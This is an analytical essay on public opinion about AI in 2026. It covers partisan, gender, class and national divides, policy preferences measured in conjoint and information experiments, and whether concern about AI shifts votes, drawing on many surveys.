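Other surveys from 2026 found hardly any divide between the parties. In a July survey by the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026), 85% of Democrats, 87% of independents and 84% of Republicans thought AI was at least somewhat risky for society. Annenberg's summer survey found a five-point gap between the parties on AI's overall effect, which could be due to chance. These results are compatible with YouGov's if nearly everyone sees some risk but Democrats think it is greater, because asking whether AI is at least "somewhat risky" can't detect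 that difference. The dates may also matter, because YouGov's survey and the AP-NORC poll that found a 22-point party gap on the pace of AI were both from late September.

People may judge AI partly by who is in charge of it. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* reports that Democrats and independents doubt that government policy will ensure appropriate use, while Republicans are divided. Republicans were also the more worried party when a Democrat was president. If this explanation is right, the gap between the parties should close or reverse under the next Democratic president. It doesn't explain everything, though, since conservatives were as worried about the end of humanity in 2026 as in 2023, despite the change of president.

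A partisan divide is forming over how serious the danger is and how much the government should do about it. But Annenberg's figures don't show Republicans turning against regulation. The share of Republicans who said the government had done too little rose from 53% in spring to 58% in summer, while among Democrats it rose from 77% to 80%. Both increases could be due to chance. Republican opposition to new data centres in their own area rose from 39% to 54%, which is too large an increase to be due to chance. The 58% is probably the most important figure for a Republican lawmaker, because it means that most of the party's own supporters want more regulation.

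### Why women are more sceptical

Beatrice Magistro and her colleagues had repeatedly found women more sceptical of AI than men but couldn't fully explain why, according to Caltech's *New Study Examines Gender Differences in Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence Risk*. A team led by Sophie Borwein, which included Magistro, then tested two explanations, that women generally dislike risk more than men do and that they are more exposed to harm from AI. The team surveyed 3,049 Americans and Canadians from YouGov's opt-in panel (Hedrih, 2026, *Women perceive AI as riskier than men do, study finds*).

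Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026) reports that women were about 11% more likely than men to think AI's risks outweigh its benefits. This is similar to the well-known gap between men and women in attitudes to foreign trade. Participants rated from 0 to 10 whether AI's risks outweigh its benefits. They also chose between $1,000 for certain and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so people who take the certain money are risk-averse.

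Borwein and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants read about a company adopting generative AI, and varied the probability that this would increase employment there. When job gains were certain, men and women supported the plan equally. As the probability fell, women's support dropped faster. So women seem to want better odds before they accept AI, rather than rejecting it as such. If that holds outside the experiment, a credible guarantee for workers would win over more women than men.

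Risk aversion, as measured by the lottery question, doesn't fully explain why women are more sceptical of AI. If it did, risk-averse men and women would see AI in the same way. The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds* reports that men and women who took the gamble saw similar risks, but risk-averse women saw more risk than risk-averse men. The lottery question may be too crude to capture the full difference in risk aversion, since it groups people who slightly prefer the certain money with those who would never gamble. Or something else may be adding to women's concern.

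The researchers' other explanation was exposure to AI at work, but the evidence for it is weaker. They estimated exposure roughly, from education and field of work. Fortune (2026) reports that women saw AI as riskier than men did both in jobs that AI complements and in jobs at risk of automation. Differences in the jobs men and women hold therefore can't explain the whole gap.

In the King's College London survey, 58% of male students and 38% of female students thought AI was positive for the UK, though only 5% of the men and 6% of the women said they didn't use AI tools. Lack of familiarity is therefore a poor explanation for the gap among British students, although Fortune also mentions research showing that women are less familiar with AI tools and less persistent in using them. The students' 20-point gap is twice the one in the general public, where 33% of men and 23% of women thought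 AI was positive for the UK. Men and women have similar views of AI's capability. Among British workers, 41% of men and 39% of women said AI could do at least some of their work as well as they could.

*The social anatomy of AI anxiety*, a study of 1,151 people, found small differences between women and men, and their direction depended on the type of fear. Women scored higher on suspicion of technology and fear of a machine revolt, while men were more anxious about AI replacing them at work. The average gap on job anxiety was about an eighth of the typical spread between individuals.

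### Employers expect gains and workers doubt them

The polling firm Opinium carried out the King's College London survey in April 2026. It interviewed 2,000 members of the UK public (1,215 of them workers), 1,000 university students and 506 senior decision-makers in businesses with at least 11 staff. It asked all groups many of the same questions.

| View | Public | Workers | Students | Employers |
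|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excited about new job opportunities from AI | 28% | 35% | 56% | 69% |
| AI will eliminate far more jobs than it creates | 57% | 54% | 55% | 37% |
| Worried about the economic impact of job losses | 69% | 69% | 68% | 63% |
| AI's economic gains will go mainly to investors and large companies | 65% | 64% | 57% | 58% |

Employers are much more hopeful than workers about new jobs, but most of them agree that investors and large companies will get most of the gains. Employers are also more likely than the public to expect AI to increase inequality (60% to 51%).

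Workers have some reason for their doubts. Half of employers said they would see redundancies due to AI as a straightforward decision or a positive step. Of employers already using AI, 22% had cut jobs or reduced hiring because of it. When King's asked what companies will do with the savings from AI, 38% of employers and 18% of workers said companies would hire people in new roles.

King's asked employers how AI would affect their own organisations over the next five years, and asked the public about jobs in general. Of the employers, 23% expected AI mainly to replace workers, compared with 47% of the public. This gap is hard to interpret because people are often gloomier about the country than about themselves. Only 38% of workers worried that AI would replace them in their own job, and 55% did not.

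People are also more likely to say that AI is harming people's thinking in general than that it is harming their own. King's asked half its public sample whether AI was making people's ability to think for themselves better or worse, and 60% said worse. It asked the other half about their own ability, and 27% said worse. Because each person answered only one version, nobody could adjust one answer to fit the other. Part of the gap exists because 18% of the second group don't use AI tools, so AI can hardly have harmed their thinking. Leaving them out raises the 27% to about a third, still far below 60%. Either people overestimate the harm to others or they fail to notice it in themselves.

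Students have the most experience with AI, with 77% using it at least a few times a month compared with 46% of workers, but male and female students disagree sharply about its effects. Among male students, 41% said AI was improving their ability to think and 28% said it was making it worse, compared with 26% and 46% of female students.

### Why some countries are more hopeful

People in Asia and Latin America tend to be excited about AI, while people in Europe and North America are more often nervous, according to Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026). On average across its 32 countries, the two feelings are almost equally common. Ipsos' *The British reserve* reports that 62% of Britons are nervous, compared with an average of 50%, and 29% are excited, some 20 points below average. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025), Pew's international survey,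 found more people concerned than excited. Pew makes people choose which feeling is stronger, while Ipsos asks about each separately and so counts someone who feels both in both groups.

Hope for economic growth is one explanation. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands*, which covers the previous year's survey, says that excitement about AI "seems tied to economic outlooks". Trust in government is another explanation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* finds that Southeast Asian countries are both the most optimistic about AI and the most trusting of their own governments to regulate it. But countries differ in many ways at once, and general confidence about the future could produce both optimism about AI and trust in government.

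Data on individuals give a better test. *Will AI Take My Job?* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed answers from 48,403 people in 16 Latin American countries, collected between 2017 and 2023 by Latinobarómetro, a regional opinion survey. It measured how much each characteristic reveals about a person's fear of losing work to AI or robots. In 2023, expectations for the national economy revealed about twice as much as trust in government did. That favours the growth explanation, though trust matters more in some countries, notably Chile.

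Knowing people's country or education does little to help predict their answers. Cremaschi and colleagues use mutual information, which measures how far knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. A rough calculation from their 2023 results suggests that knowing people's country reduces uncertainty about their answers by about 2%, and knowing their education by about 0.2%. Knowing their sex barely reduces it. The researchers call education the most consistent predictor, and less educated people are more afraid, but most of the variation is between people with the same education in the same country.

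Their figures on change over time are much less reliable, because the question kept changing. In 2017, Latinobarómetro asked whether AI and robots would destroy more jobs than they create. In 2018, it asked whether robots would take the respondent's job or a family member's, and in 2020 and 2023 it asked only about the respondent's own job within ten years. About 84% agreed in 2018, but fewer than half did in 2020. The researchers accept that the wording probably inflated the 2018 figure. The answer options may have changed too, since no one strongly disagreed in 2018 but at least 12% did in each later survey. Only the 2020 and 2023 surveys are similar enough to compare, and fear hardly changed between them.

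In 2023, just under half of Latin Americans expected to lose their jobs to robots within ten years. In the British and American surveys, about four in ten workers were worried about losing their jobs or hours to AI. Expecting to lose a job isn't the same as worrying about it, but the comparison doesn't suggest that people in an "excited" region feel more secure in their jobs. They may expect AI to bring growth and better services even if they lose their jobs to it.

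People's jobs could also affect their views, since AI that writes and programs threatens office workers more than farm workers. King's cites an International Monetary Fund estimate that 70% of UK workers have jobs with tasks AI could do or improve, compared with about 60% in other advanced economies. This difference may not explain Britain's unusual nervousness, because Britons seem unaware of how many jobs are exposed. The typical guess in the King's survey was 35%.

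Some of the contrast between regions comes from who answers the survey. Ipsos interviews people online, and in poorer countries internet users are more likely than other people to be educated, well paid and living in cities. This could matter because answers vary with income. Across the 32 countries, 70% of high-income workers said AI had saved them time, compared with 60% of middle-income workers and 54% of low-income workers. If a country had equal numbers of workers in each income band and Ipsos reached only the richest, it would report 70% when the true figure was about 61%. That nine-point bias is less than half the gap between Britain and the average for excitement, so the contrast between regions is probably real but smaller than it looks. However, the bias could be larger for excitement than for time saved, or in countries where city and village life differ more.

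### Are the most exposed people the most opposed?

The widest of these divides is between employers and the British public, with 66% of employers and 28% of the public saying AI will create enough new jobs to replace those lost. American Democrats and Republicans are 24 points apart on whether the risks are very serious, and British men and women differ by about 10 to 12 points on most general questions about AI. Differences between countries can partly reflect how many people say they don't know. Americans are more likely than Britons to expect enough new jobs (35% to 28%), but Britons are twice as likely to say they don't know. Among people with an opinion, the figures are 40% and 37%.

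None of these divides closely matches how exposed people are to AI. British graduates are more exposed than other workers and seem aware of it. 49% say AI can already do at least some of their work to their standard, compared with 33% of non-graduates. They are more worried about AI replacing them (45% to 34%), but also more excited that it might make their job easier or more interesting (41% to 28%), and more of those who use it say it makes them better at their work. In Latin America, less educated people were more afraid. The question there was mostly about robots, which people may associate with factories, while the British survey asked about AI when it could write reports and computer code.

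In the United States, people who don't use AI are the most negative about it. In Annenberg's survey, 54% of non-users expect it to be bad for the country, compared with 29% of heavy users, though some non-users probably avoid AI because they dislike it. But nearly equal shares, 58% of non-users and 57% of heavy users, expect it to harm jobs. Employed heavy users are also about as worried about their own jobs as non-users are. People who know AI well can like what it does for them and still expect it to eliminate jobs, perhaps including their own. A graduate in that position might support a rule that keeps a person responsible for the work but oppose one that keeps AI out of it.

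## Which policies people want, and what changes their minds

Lawmakers can't tell from people's worry about AI which policy to adopt. A worried graduate might want strict safety rules, a retraining course or a tax on companies that replace their staff, and most polls let her approve of all three. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) made people choose, using a conjoint experiment they ran in December 2025 with 14,239 adults from online panels in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States.

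### Choosing between rules

Each respondent compared nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI, three each on the workplace, policing and warfare. Three features of each proposal varied at random. Its purpose was to strengthen either "people's safety against AI harms" or technological innovation in AI. Either government authorities or technology firms would develop it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Before each set of three pairs, respondents read a short text on the benefits and risks of AI in that field, partly so that "innovation" would not seem vaguer than "safety".

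The purpose of a proposal mattered most. Proposals to strengthen safety were 12 percentage points more likely to win than proposals to strengthen innovation (about 56% versus about 44%).

This understates the preference for safety. In about 43% of pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so purpose could not decide the winner, and these pairs pull both averages towards 50%. If *p* is how often safety won when it was up against innovation, then:

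(0.43 × 50%) + (0.57 × *p*) = 56%

This gives a *p* of about 60%, so people preferred safety to innovation by roughly three to two when they had to choose. The other two features had only about a quarter of the effect. After the same correction, people preferred government rules to rules from technology firms by roughly 53% to 47%, and international rules to national ones by about the same margin.

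A 60% success rate could mean that six in ten people choose safety every time, or that everybody chooses it six times in ten. A politician who opposed safety rules would have more to fear in the first case.

Many of these preferences are probably weak. The proposal listed first in each pair won 55.8% of the time. Being listed first therefore helped a proposal about half as much as aiming at safety did when a safety proposal was paired with an innovation one. This can't have biased the results, because safety and innovation proposals came first equally often. About 39% of respondents also failed a demanding attention check, which told them to ignore a question about their news sources and tick only "Radio" and "TikTok". If all of them had chosen between proposals at random, dropping them would have raised the 12-point gap to about 20 points. Dropping them raised it only slightly, so most of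 them must have had some preference.

### Safety at work

The preference for safety was about as strong for the workplace as for policing and warfare. People wanted governments to make the rules for police and armies, but had no clear preference between governments and technology firms on workplace rules. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people accept private authority more readily at work because companies run workplaces. The available answers may also have affected this result. Unions and ordinary employers negotiate many of the rules people work under, but neither was an option, so people who wanted their union to bargain over AI had to choose between governments and technology firms.

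"Safety" at work is also ambiguous, since it could mean protection from an algorithm that sets impossible targets or from losing one's job. The experiment therefore shows that people want workplace rules to protect them, but not whether they want any work reserved for humans. Some other results suggest what they have in mind. People who thought AI was risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them badly preferred safety more strongly. People on the left and right hardly differed, and support for regulation in general didn't vary significantly with occupation, although Lundgren and Tallberg sorted jobs into only a few broad groups.

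### Differences between countries and classes

The table shows how strongly people agreed, on average, that AI requires regulation (on a scale from 1 to 7) and which features they preferred. "No clear preference" means the difference could be due to chance.

| Country | AI requires regulation | Purpose | Who develops the rules | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.59 | No clear preference | Government | National |
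| United Kingdom | 5.54 | Safety | Government | International |
| United States | 5.40 | Safety | Government | No clear preference |
| Germany | 5.30 | Safety | Government | International |
| Brazil | 5.28 | Safety | Technology firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | 5.07 | Safety | No clear preference | International |
| India | 4.77 | Safety, weakly | No clear preference | International |

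People in five of the seven countries surveyed preferred international rules. The exceptions were China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, where people may think shared rules would make their country lose its lead. Respondents in the other five countries have less to lose and may hope an international body would give them some influence over foreign companies.

The results for India and South Africa are less certain than results from samples of about 2,000 would normally be. Few people with little schooling joined the panels there, so Lundgren and Tallberg weighted some of them to count as more than 16 average respondents each. By a standard approximation, each of these samples provides about as much information as 300 equally weighted people would. Without the weights, the preference for safety becomes clear in both India and China, and Indians prefer government rules. Some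 of the "no clear preference" entries may therefore be due to imprecise measurement.

Lundgren and Tallberg also compared 1,632 "elite" respondents, who had high education, a high income and a professional or managerial job, with 6,446 people who had none of these. The gap in favor of safety was 8.5 points smaller among the elite. If the gap in the other group was close to the overall 12 points, it was only 3 or 4 points among the elite. But the elite's preference for government over technology firms was 8.6 points stronger.

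Lawmakers, their advisers and the executives who lobby them mostly belong to this elite, so they may underestimate how much other people want safety to come first. But part of the gap may reflect differences between countries rather than classes. High earners made up 35% of the Chinese sample and 48% of the Indian one, compared with about 13% in Britain, Germany and the United States. An elite group drawn from all seven countries therefore includes many people from China and India, where the preference for safety is weak at every income level.

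Lundgren and Tallberg conclude that the American approach, which they describe as favoring innovation, self-regulation and national rules, fits public preferences worst. Adding up the three gaps suggests that a proposal with those features would win about 41% of its contests, and that international safety rules made by governments would win about 59%. A politician who offered the less popular package would be at a real disadvantage, but not a decisive one. On average, people rated even the less popular features above the midpoint between opposing and supporting a proposal.

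### Would people trade jobs for lower prices?

None of these proposals had a price, but a rule that slows automation may make goods and services more expensive. In *Attitudes toward artificial intelligence (AI) and globalization*, Magistro, Borwein and colleagues tested how people weigh prices against jobs. They gave 6,000 Americans and Canadians scenarios that combined different changes in employment and prices. The cause was generative AI for some respondents and offshoring, in which a company moves work abroad, for others. YouGov carried out the survey in November 2023, according to Magistro (2026) in *Mapping the Mindsets*, so the answers may have changed since then.

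In every scenario, prices affected people's judgements at least as much as jobs did, even though about eight in ten Americans in AP-NORC's poll called protecting workers a very or extremely important goal for AI policy. People can sincerely want to protect workers and still be swayed by lower prices. Respondents, especially Democrats, also favored AI over offshoring, so they care about who or what takes over the work as well as how many jobs disappear.

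In an earlier experiment, the same team asked about 8,000 people in Australia, Canada, the UK and the US whether it was fair for a company to introduce a new labor-saving technology (Magistro, Loewen and colleagues, 2024, *Attitudes toward automation and the demand for policies addressing job loss*). Price cuts of 20–50% made people much more likely to call it fair. Job losses and wage cuts made them less likely to, and wage rises had no effect. Whether the company produced cars, planes, smartphones or vaccines made no difference.

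However, how much prices matter compared with jobs depends on the size of the changes the researchers chose. A price cut of 20–50% is very large, and every customer gets it, while the job losses affect one company's staff. The scenarios also presented the lower price as a fact. Outside an experiment, customers would have to trust the company to pass on its savings. Eight in ten Americans told Bentley University's pollsters that companies had raised prices more than necessary. A politician who defended automation by promising lower prices would probably persuade fewer people than the experiment suggests.

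### Why retraining comes first

Magistro's team also asked the 6,000 Americans and Canadians what government should do about job losses. Northeastern University's *Americans and Canadians agree* reports that retraining was the most popular answer among supporters of every party, followed by tighter regulation and then a larger safety net. Trade barriers and immigration restrictions were also on the list, so they must have ranked lower. Vandenbroeck, who reprints the team's article in *Foreign Affairs*, gives retraining an average score of about four out of five. In the earlier four-country experiment, retraining was also the favorite, and limits on trade and on skilled immigration were the least popular of eight policies.

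Respondents rated each policy separately, so they did not have to choose between spending money on retraining and spending it on the others. Retraining may also be popular partly because the term is vague. Magistro points out that it could mean teaching people to use AI or preparing them for work that AI affects less. A designer who wants to learn new software and one who wants to become an electrician can both support it. Neither version keeps a job for a human, because both prepare workers for AI changing their work or taking it over. Retraining therefore doesn't address the concerns of someone who objects on principle to an AI priest or judge.

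The policies people favor depend partly on what they expect AI to do. Researchers used a statistical method to group respondents who gave similar answers about AI's economic effects. "Complementers" expect AI to help workers, "substituters" expect it to replace them, "skeptics" doubt it will have the promised effects, and "uncertains" don't know. Substituters were more likely to support immigration restrictions, taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI, while complementers preferred retraining, education and social insurance. *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes this as a choice between delaying job losses and helping people adapt to them.

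People who fear replacement by AI want less immigration, which is odd because closing a border doesn't stop a company from buying software. They may see immigrants and machines as rivals for the same jobs, or they may be conservatives, who tend to want less immigration anyway. Northeastern University reports that people who see AI as a substitute for workers leaned conservative, while those who see it as a complement leaned liberal.

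That may no longer be true. In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to expect AI to be bad for jobs. If people who fear replacement now lean Democratic, support for restricting AI may now lean Democratic too, though these Democrats probably haven't adopted the substituters' views on immigration. Magistro and two colleagues have funding for a two-year project to track how these beliefs change.

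### What happens when people learn more

Correlations between beliefs and policy preferences don't show that changing a belief would change the policy a person wants. Experiments that tell people something new about AI, or let them use it, are a better test. Much of the evidence predates 2025, including *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023), *Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) and the four-country experiment on fairness. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues ran the largest experiment in October and November 2024 and published it in 2026 as *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*.

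| Experiment | Participants | What they learned or did | Effect on policy views |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golin and Rauh | 4,284 US workers | Learned how likely people in their occupation thought they were to lose their jobs to automation | Workers who got bad news wanted higher taxes and a larger basic income |
| Magistro and colleagues | About 8,000 people in four countries | Read about the costs of automation, with or without its benefits | No difference between groups |
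| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 working-age adults in the UK | Used generative AI | More support for progressive social policy |
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy | Read an optimistic, pessimistic or balanced political statement | Demand for intervention changed by between −2.6 and +6.7 percentage points |

#### News about one's own job

Golin and Rauh first asked workers how likely they were to lose their job, or fail to find one, because of automation in the next ten years. The average answer was 35%. They then told some of the workers the average answer that people in the same occupation had given in a 2020 survey. This was bad news for those who had guessed lower and good news for those who had guessed higher.

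The effect came mostly from workers who saw a figure higher than their own guess. Those who saw one at least 50 points higher raised their preferred average income tax rate by 4 percentage points and more than doubled the basic income they wanted. Few workers can have been that surprised, since the average guess in broad occupational groups ranged from less than a quarter to almost a half. The figure affected support for redistribution slightly more when workers were told it came from people in similar jobs than when they were told it came from Oxford experts.

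The experiment also shows why correlations can mislead. Among workers who received no information, those who saw no risk of losing their job wanted an average tax rate below 15%, while those who felt certain of losing it wanted about 33%. If fear caused that whole difference, a 50-point rise in perceived risk should add at least 9 points to the preferred rate, more than twice what the experiment found. Either people who fear automation tend to want higher taxes for other reasons too, or the workers who were given the risk figure only partly believed it.

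In a more recent experiment, Massimo Anelli and colleagues (2025) showed workers videos of a language model doing the core task they perform most often. According to Battiston and colleagues' summary, the videos affected support for policies that restrict the technology, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not support for ordinary redistribution. Golin and Rauh did find an effect on support for redistribution.

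The treatments may explain the difference. Telling people their risk of losing their job makes them think about lost income, which taxes and benefits can replace. A video of software doing their own task draws their attention to the software, which regulation can restrict. Another possible explanation is that generative AI had become familiar by 2025, so workers may have found it easier to imagine rules for it. If the treatments are the reason, seeing AI do their work will make people want rules on its use more than compensation for its effects.

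#### News about the economy

General information about automation seems to have less effect on policy preferences. In the four-country experiment, one group read only about automation's drawbacks, another read a vague description of its drawbacks and benefits, and a third saw figures for both. The two groups that read about benefits thought automation was fairer than the first group did. The vague description had the larger effect, perhaps because people imagined large gains. But support for the eight policies was the same in all three groups. Because every group read about automation, the comparison can't show whether reading about it at all changed which policies people wanted.

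Melanie Arntz and colleagues (2022) told people that automation has no net effect on total employment. Golin and Rauh report that this reduced concern on average, but that reactions depended on what people already believed. A government that published the same message could therefore reduce demand for protection among voters who expect mass unemployment and raise it among those who expect a jobs boom.

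Prior beliefs also mattered in Battiston and colleagues' experiment, in which some participants read a statement by a fictitious politician and a comparison group read none. In the comparison group, 64% wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. A pessimistic statement, which predicted fewer jobs and worse conditions, raised that share by 6.7 points. A balanced statement raised it by 4 points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. The optimistic statement reduced demand for intervention only among people who had been pessimistic, while the other two raised concern about job losses mostly among people who had been optimistic. Political messages about AI may therefore bring optimists and pessimists closer together, at least when each group hears the other's argument.

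The team describes the results as similar in all three countries, but the pessimistic statement raised demand for intervention by 10.8 points in Italy, 6.3 in the United States and 2.7 in Germany. The difference between Italy and Germany is larger than chance would usually produce.

Support for particular policies didn't closely match the desire for politicians to act. All three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly raised support for redistribution, education and constraints on large technology companies. For these policies, raising the subject apparently mattered more than whether the message was hopeful or gloomy. However, support for taxing companies that use robots was higher after the pessimistic statement than after the optimistic one. None of the statements changed how likely people thought they were to lose their own jobs, so those who wanted more intervention were probably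 thinking of other people's jobs.

About two months later, the team questioned 2,991 of the participants again and found no remaining differences between the groups. In this smaller survey, the margin of error for comparing those who had read the pessimistic statement with those who had read none was about 5 points, so it would probably have detected the original effect of 6.7 points, but not one half that size. A single reading also can't show the effect of repeating a message, as real campaigns do. The team also gave participants a chance to support real petitions, and the optimistic and balanced statements made them slightly less willing to sign one.

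#### Trying AI

Haslberger and colleagues found that adults who used generative AI in their experiment became more positive about it and no more worried about their own jobs, but their support for progressive social policy rose. This doesn't fit the usual theory that people want a stronger welfare state as insurance against losing their own job. Perhaps people who see what AI can do start to think about how it will affect others, or they expect it to make the country richer and want everyone to share the gains.

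If this result holds for the millions of people who have since started using AI, familiarity won't remove the demand for government action. It could make people less hostile to AI and more supportive of benefits that compensate those who lose work. But the experiment tested brief use in Britain in 2024 or earlier, when AI could do much less of a person's job. People who now see AI finish a whole day's work may react more like the workers in Anelli's study.

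*Generative AI, the Future of Work, and Policy Preferences*, an experiment registered in June 2026, could help resolve these differences. Under the registered plan, each participant will receive information on one of six topics: how to use AI, risks to jobs, new opportunities for workers, biased algorithms, threats to privacy, or international competition. All participants will then answer the same questions about redistribution, regulation, and their willingness to retrain, so the experiment can show whether information about jobs changes demand for regulation more than information about privacy does.

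### Measures that seem to cost nothing

People readily support policies whose costs they don't see. In Battiston and colleagues' survey, participants could tick as many of nine policies as they liked. Golin and Rauh found that workers who got bad news about their occupation became more supportive of government-funded retraining for adults, but no more likely to say that they would retrain or change occupation themselves. They also became more inclined to join a union, which might protect the job they already had.

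Current polls show a similar contrast. Most of Rutgers' respondents want organisations to disclose when AI evaluates someone, which an employer might do by adding one line to a form. A far smaller share of Anthropic's respondents put slowing AI development among their top three measures. Part of that gap arises because only Anthropic made people choose between measures.

Sponsors can influence the result too. Data for Progress, the progressive firm that found wide support for Sanders and Casar's pause, offered voters no milder alternative. A conservative or industry sponsor could just as easily find low support for regulation by asking only about its drawbacks.

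Most of Quinnipiac's respondents did accept slower AI development in return for independent safety standards. But few people would notice slower development in their daily lives the way they would notice a higher bill. A law keeping human pharmacists in charge of prescriptions, for example, might mean giving up the kind of price cut that Magistro's respondents valued so highly. Pollsters could measure how much people would pay for such a law by asking about it with no extra charge, with $2 added to each prescription, and with $10 added.

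## Whether concern about AI changes votes

Voters could elect lawmakers who would pass a law requiring pharmacies to keep a human pharmacist. But an opinion about AI changes a vote only if the issue matters enough to the voter to compete with everything else she votes on, which political scientists call salience. The candidates must also differ on the issue, and she must know that they do.

An opinion that most people hold can change very few votes. Suppose that 80% of voters in a hypothetical district want stricter rules on AI, 15% of those care enough to vote on the issue, and half of that group know that the candidates disagree about it. Then 6% of the electorate votes because of AI. If two-thirds of them would have picked the same candidate anyway, only 2% switch. That can still decide a close race, because each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which changes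 the margin by 4 points. If the candidates agree about AI, nobody has a reason to switch over it.

### What industrial robots did to votes

*Political Machinery* (2018), by Carl Benedikt Frey, Thor Berger and Chinchih Chen, compared local labour markets in the United States to study the political effects of an earlier technology, industrial robots. They found that Donald Trump gained more support in 2016 in places more exposed to robots. They calculated that Hillary Clinton would have won Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and with them the presidency, if exposure to robots had stopped growing a few years before the election. A small effect was enough to change the result because Trump won each of the three states by less than one percentage point.

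In a 2021 paper, Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig studied individual voters in 13 western European countries. They measured each person's vulnerability to automation by estimating which jobs someone of that age, sex and education would probably have had before robots spread, how easily machines could do those jobs, and how fast the country was installing robots. They couldn't rely on people's current jobs, because a welder who lost his job to a robot may now be a security guard. More vulnerable people were more likely to support the radical right. They were also more likely to support the radical left, but the increase was much smaller.

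Survey researchers have found little anger at automation itself. In three experiments reported in *No Rage Against the Machines*, Baobao Zhang told American workers about automation's past and likely future effects on jobs. The workers became more convinced that automation threatened American jobs, but their views on welfare, trade and immigration didn't change. Nicole Wu's *Misattributed Blame?* (2022), which used a large survey of Americans from the 2016 election, found that workers whose jobs were at higher risk of automation were more opposed to free-trade agreements and more supportive of restricting immigration, even after accounting for the usual explanations of those views.

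The two sets of findings are consistent if robots change votes by affecting people's lives rather than their opinions about robots. For example, a factory might install robots and stop hiring, leaving the town poorer and its residents looking for an explanation. Politicians blamed foreign competition and immigrants, and hardly anyone campaigned against robots, so a voter in that town could change parties because of robots without ever having thought about them. This account is partly an inference, because the two voting studies measured exposure to robots, not beliefs about them, but Wu's results are what one would expect if it were true.

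Votes that shift in this way do little to advance regulation of the technology, because they elect politicians who promised to restrict trade and immigration but made no promises about regulating machines.

AI might turn out differently, because nearly eight in ten Americans already connect it with job losses. But blaming a technology for lost jobs doesn't make people vote on it. Battiston and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Sophie Borwein and others in which offshoring raised support for candidates who would protect workers more than automation and AI did. Jacobs found no significant link between expecting to lose one's job to AI and intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party.

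### From wanting action to taking it

The experiment by Battiston and colleagues also tested whether political messages about AI make people act. The optimistic, pessimistic and balanced statements that participants read in late 2024 had changed how many wanted politicians to intervene. Among people who read no statement, 64% wanted intervention. The pessimistic statement, which promised to protect workers, had the largest effect, raising that share by 6.7 percentage points.

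The researchers then asked all participants whether they would sign one of three petitions the researchers had put on Change.org, each matching one of the statements. Among people who had read no statement, 45% said they would, with 17% choosing the pessimistic petition, 16% the balanced one and 12% the optimistic one. In the whole sample of 11,418 people, almost 43% said they would sign, but only about 3% did. Those roughly 340 people were one in 14 of those who had said yes.

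Part of that drop is due to inconvenience. The polling company didn't let the researchers put the petition link next to the question, so participants only reached it on the last screen and then had to leave the survey for another website. Signatures there are also public, so the team had added about 30 fake ones to each petition beforehand to reassure people who feared being identified.

The optimistic statement lowered the share of people willing to sign any petition by 3 points, and the balanced one lowered it by 3.5 points. The pessimistic statement persuaded more people that politicians should act but had no significant effect on their own willingness to sign. The paper's subtitle, *Politicizing AI Reduces Mobilization Potential*, is therefore too broad. A politician who wants to protect workers from AI would use something like the pessimistic statement. The researchers couldn't link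 signatures on Change.org to the statements people had read, so the experiment measured each statement's effect on intentions but not on actual signing.

Most of the people who became less willing to sign had earlier expressed no clear view of AI's effects on work. The balanced statement mainly reduced support for the optimistic petition, which fell by 3.4 points. Among people who actually signed, 52% chose the balanced petition, 36% the pessimistic one and 12% the optimistic one. Battiston and colleagues think this helps explain why parties had said so little about AI. Populist parties look for issues that split the public into angry camps, and here most people moved towards the middle. Parties also couldn't tell who would gain or lose from AI, so they didn't know whose votes to seek.

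Signing a petition is a poor proxy for voting, though. It takes more effort than voting on AI does for someone already at the polls, but that voter may have to give up the candidate she prefers on health care or taxes. The 3% who signed could therefore overstate or understate how many people would vote on AI. The team scales its result up to 6.8 million signatures in the United States, which assumes that every adult would be led through the same questions to the same link.

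The experiment also gives some indication of whether voters know candidates' positions on AI. When researchers questioned some participants again two months later, about a quarter said they had looked for a political leader's position on AI or automation. Half said they had become politically active on the subject or would in future, mostly by discussing it with family, friends and colleagues. These people had recently taken a long survey about AI, so the shares in the general public were probably lower.

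The fieldwork ended the day before Trump's second election, when neither party had made much of AI. By autumn 2026 candidates were running advertisements about data centres, companies were paying for campaigns for and against regulation, and Democrats had become much more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. The finding that political messages bring optimists and pessimists closer together is probably the one least likely to hold today. The experiment used a fictitious politician, whereas real politicians belong to parties, and voters often take their views from the party they already support. The gap between wanting action and taking it may be more likely to remain. Researchers could test this by offering the same petitions again, along with one about a local data centre, since people have been much more willing to attend public meetings about data centres.

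### How many voters put AI first

AI has risen on the list of political issues, but from near the bottom. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a report by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, reports that 16% of Americans named AI as a priority for the president and Congress in September 2026, up from 7% the previous December. By comparison, 60% named inflation and the cost of living, 44% named jobs and the economy, and 38% named health care.

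*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports the results of two October polls that asked about people's votes, one by AP-NORC of 1,119 adults and one by Gallup of registered voters. The table compares their results with Navigator's.

| Poll | How people rated the issue | AI or data centres | A higher-ranking issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator, September | A priority for the president and Congress | AI, 16% | Inflation and cost of living, 60% |
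| AP-NORC, October | Among the most important for their vote | AI, 35% | The economy, 85% |
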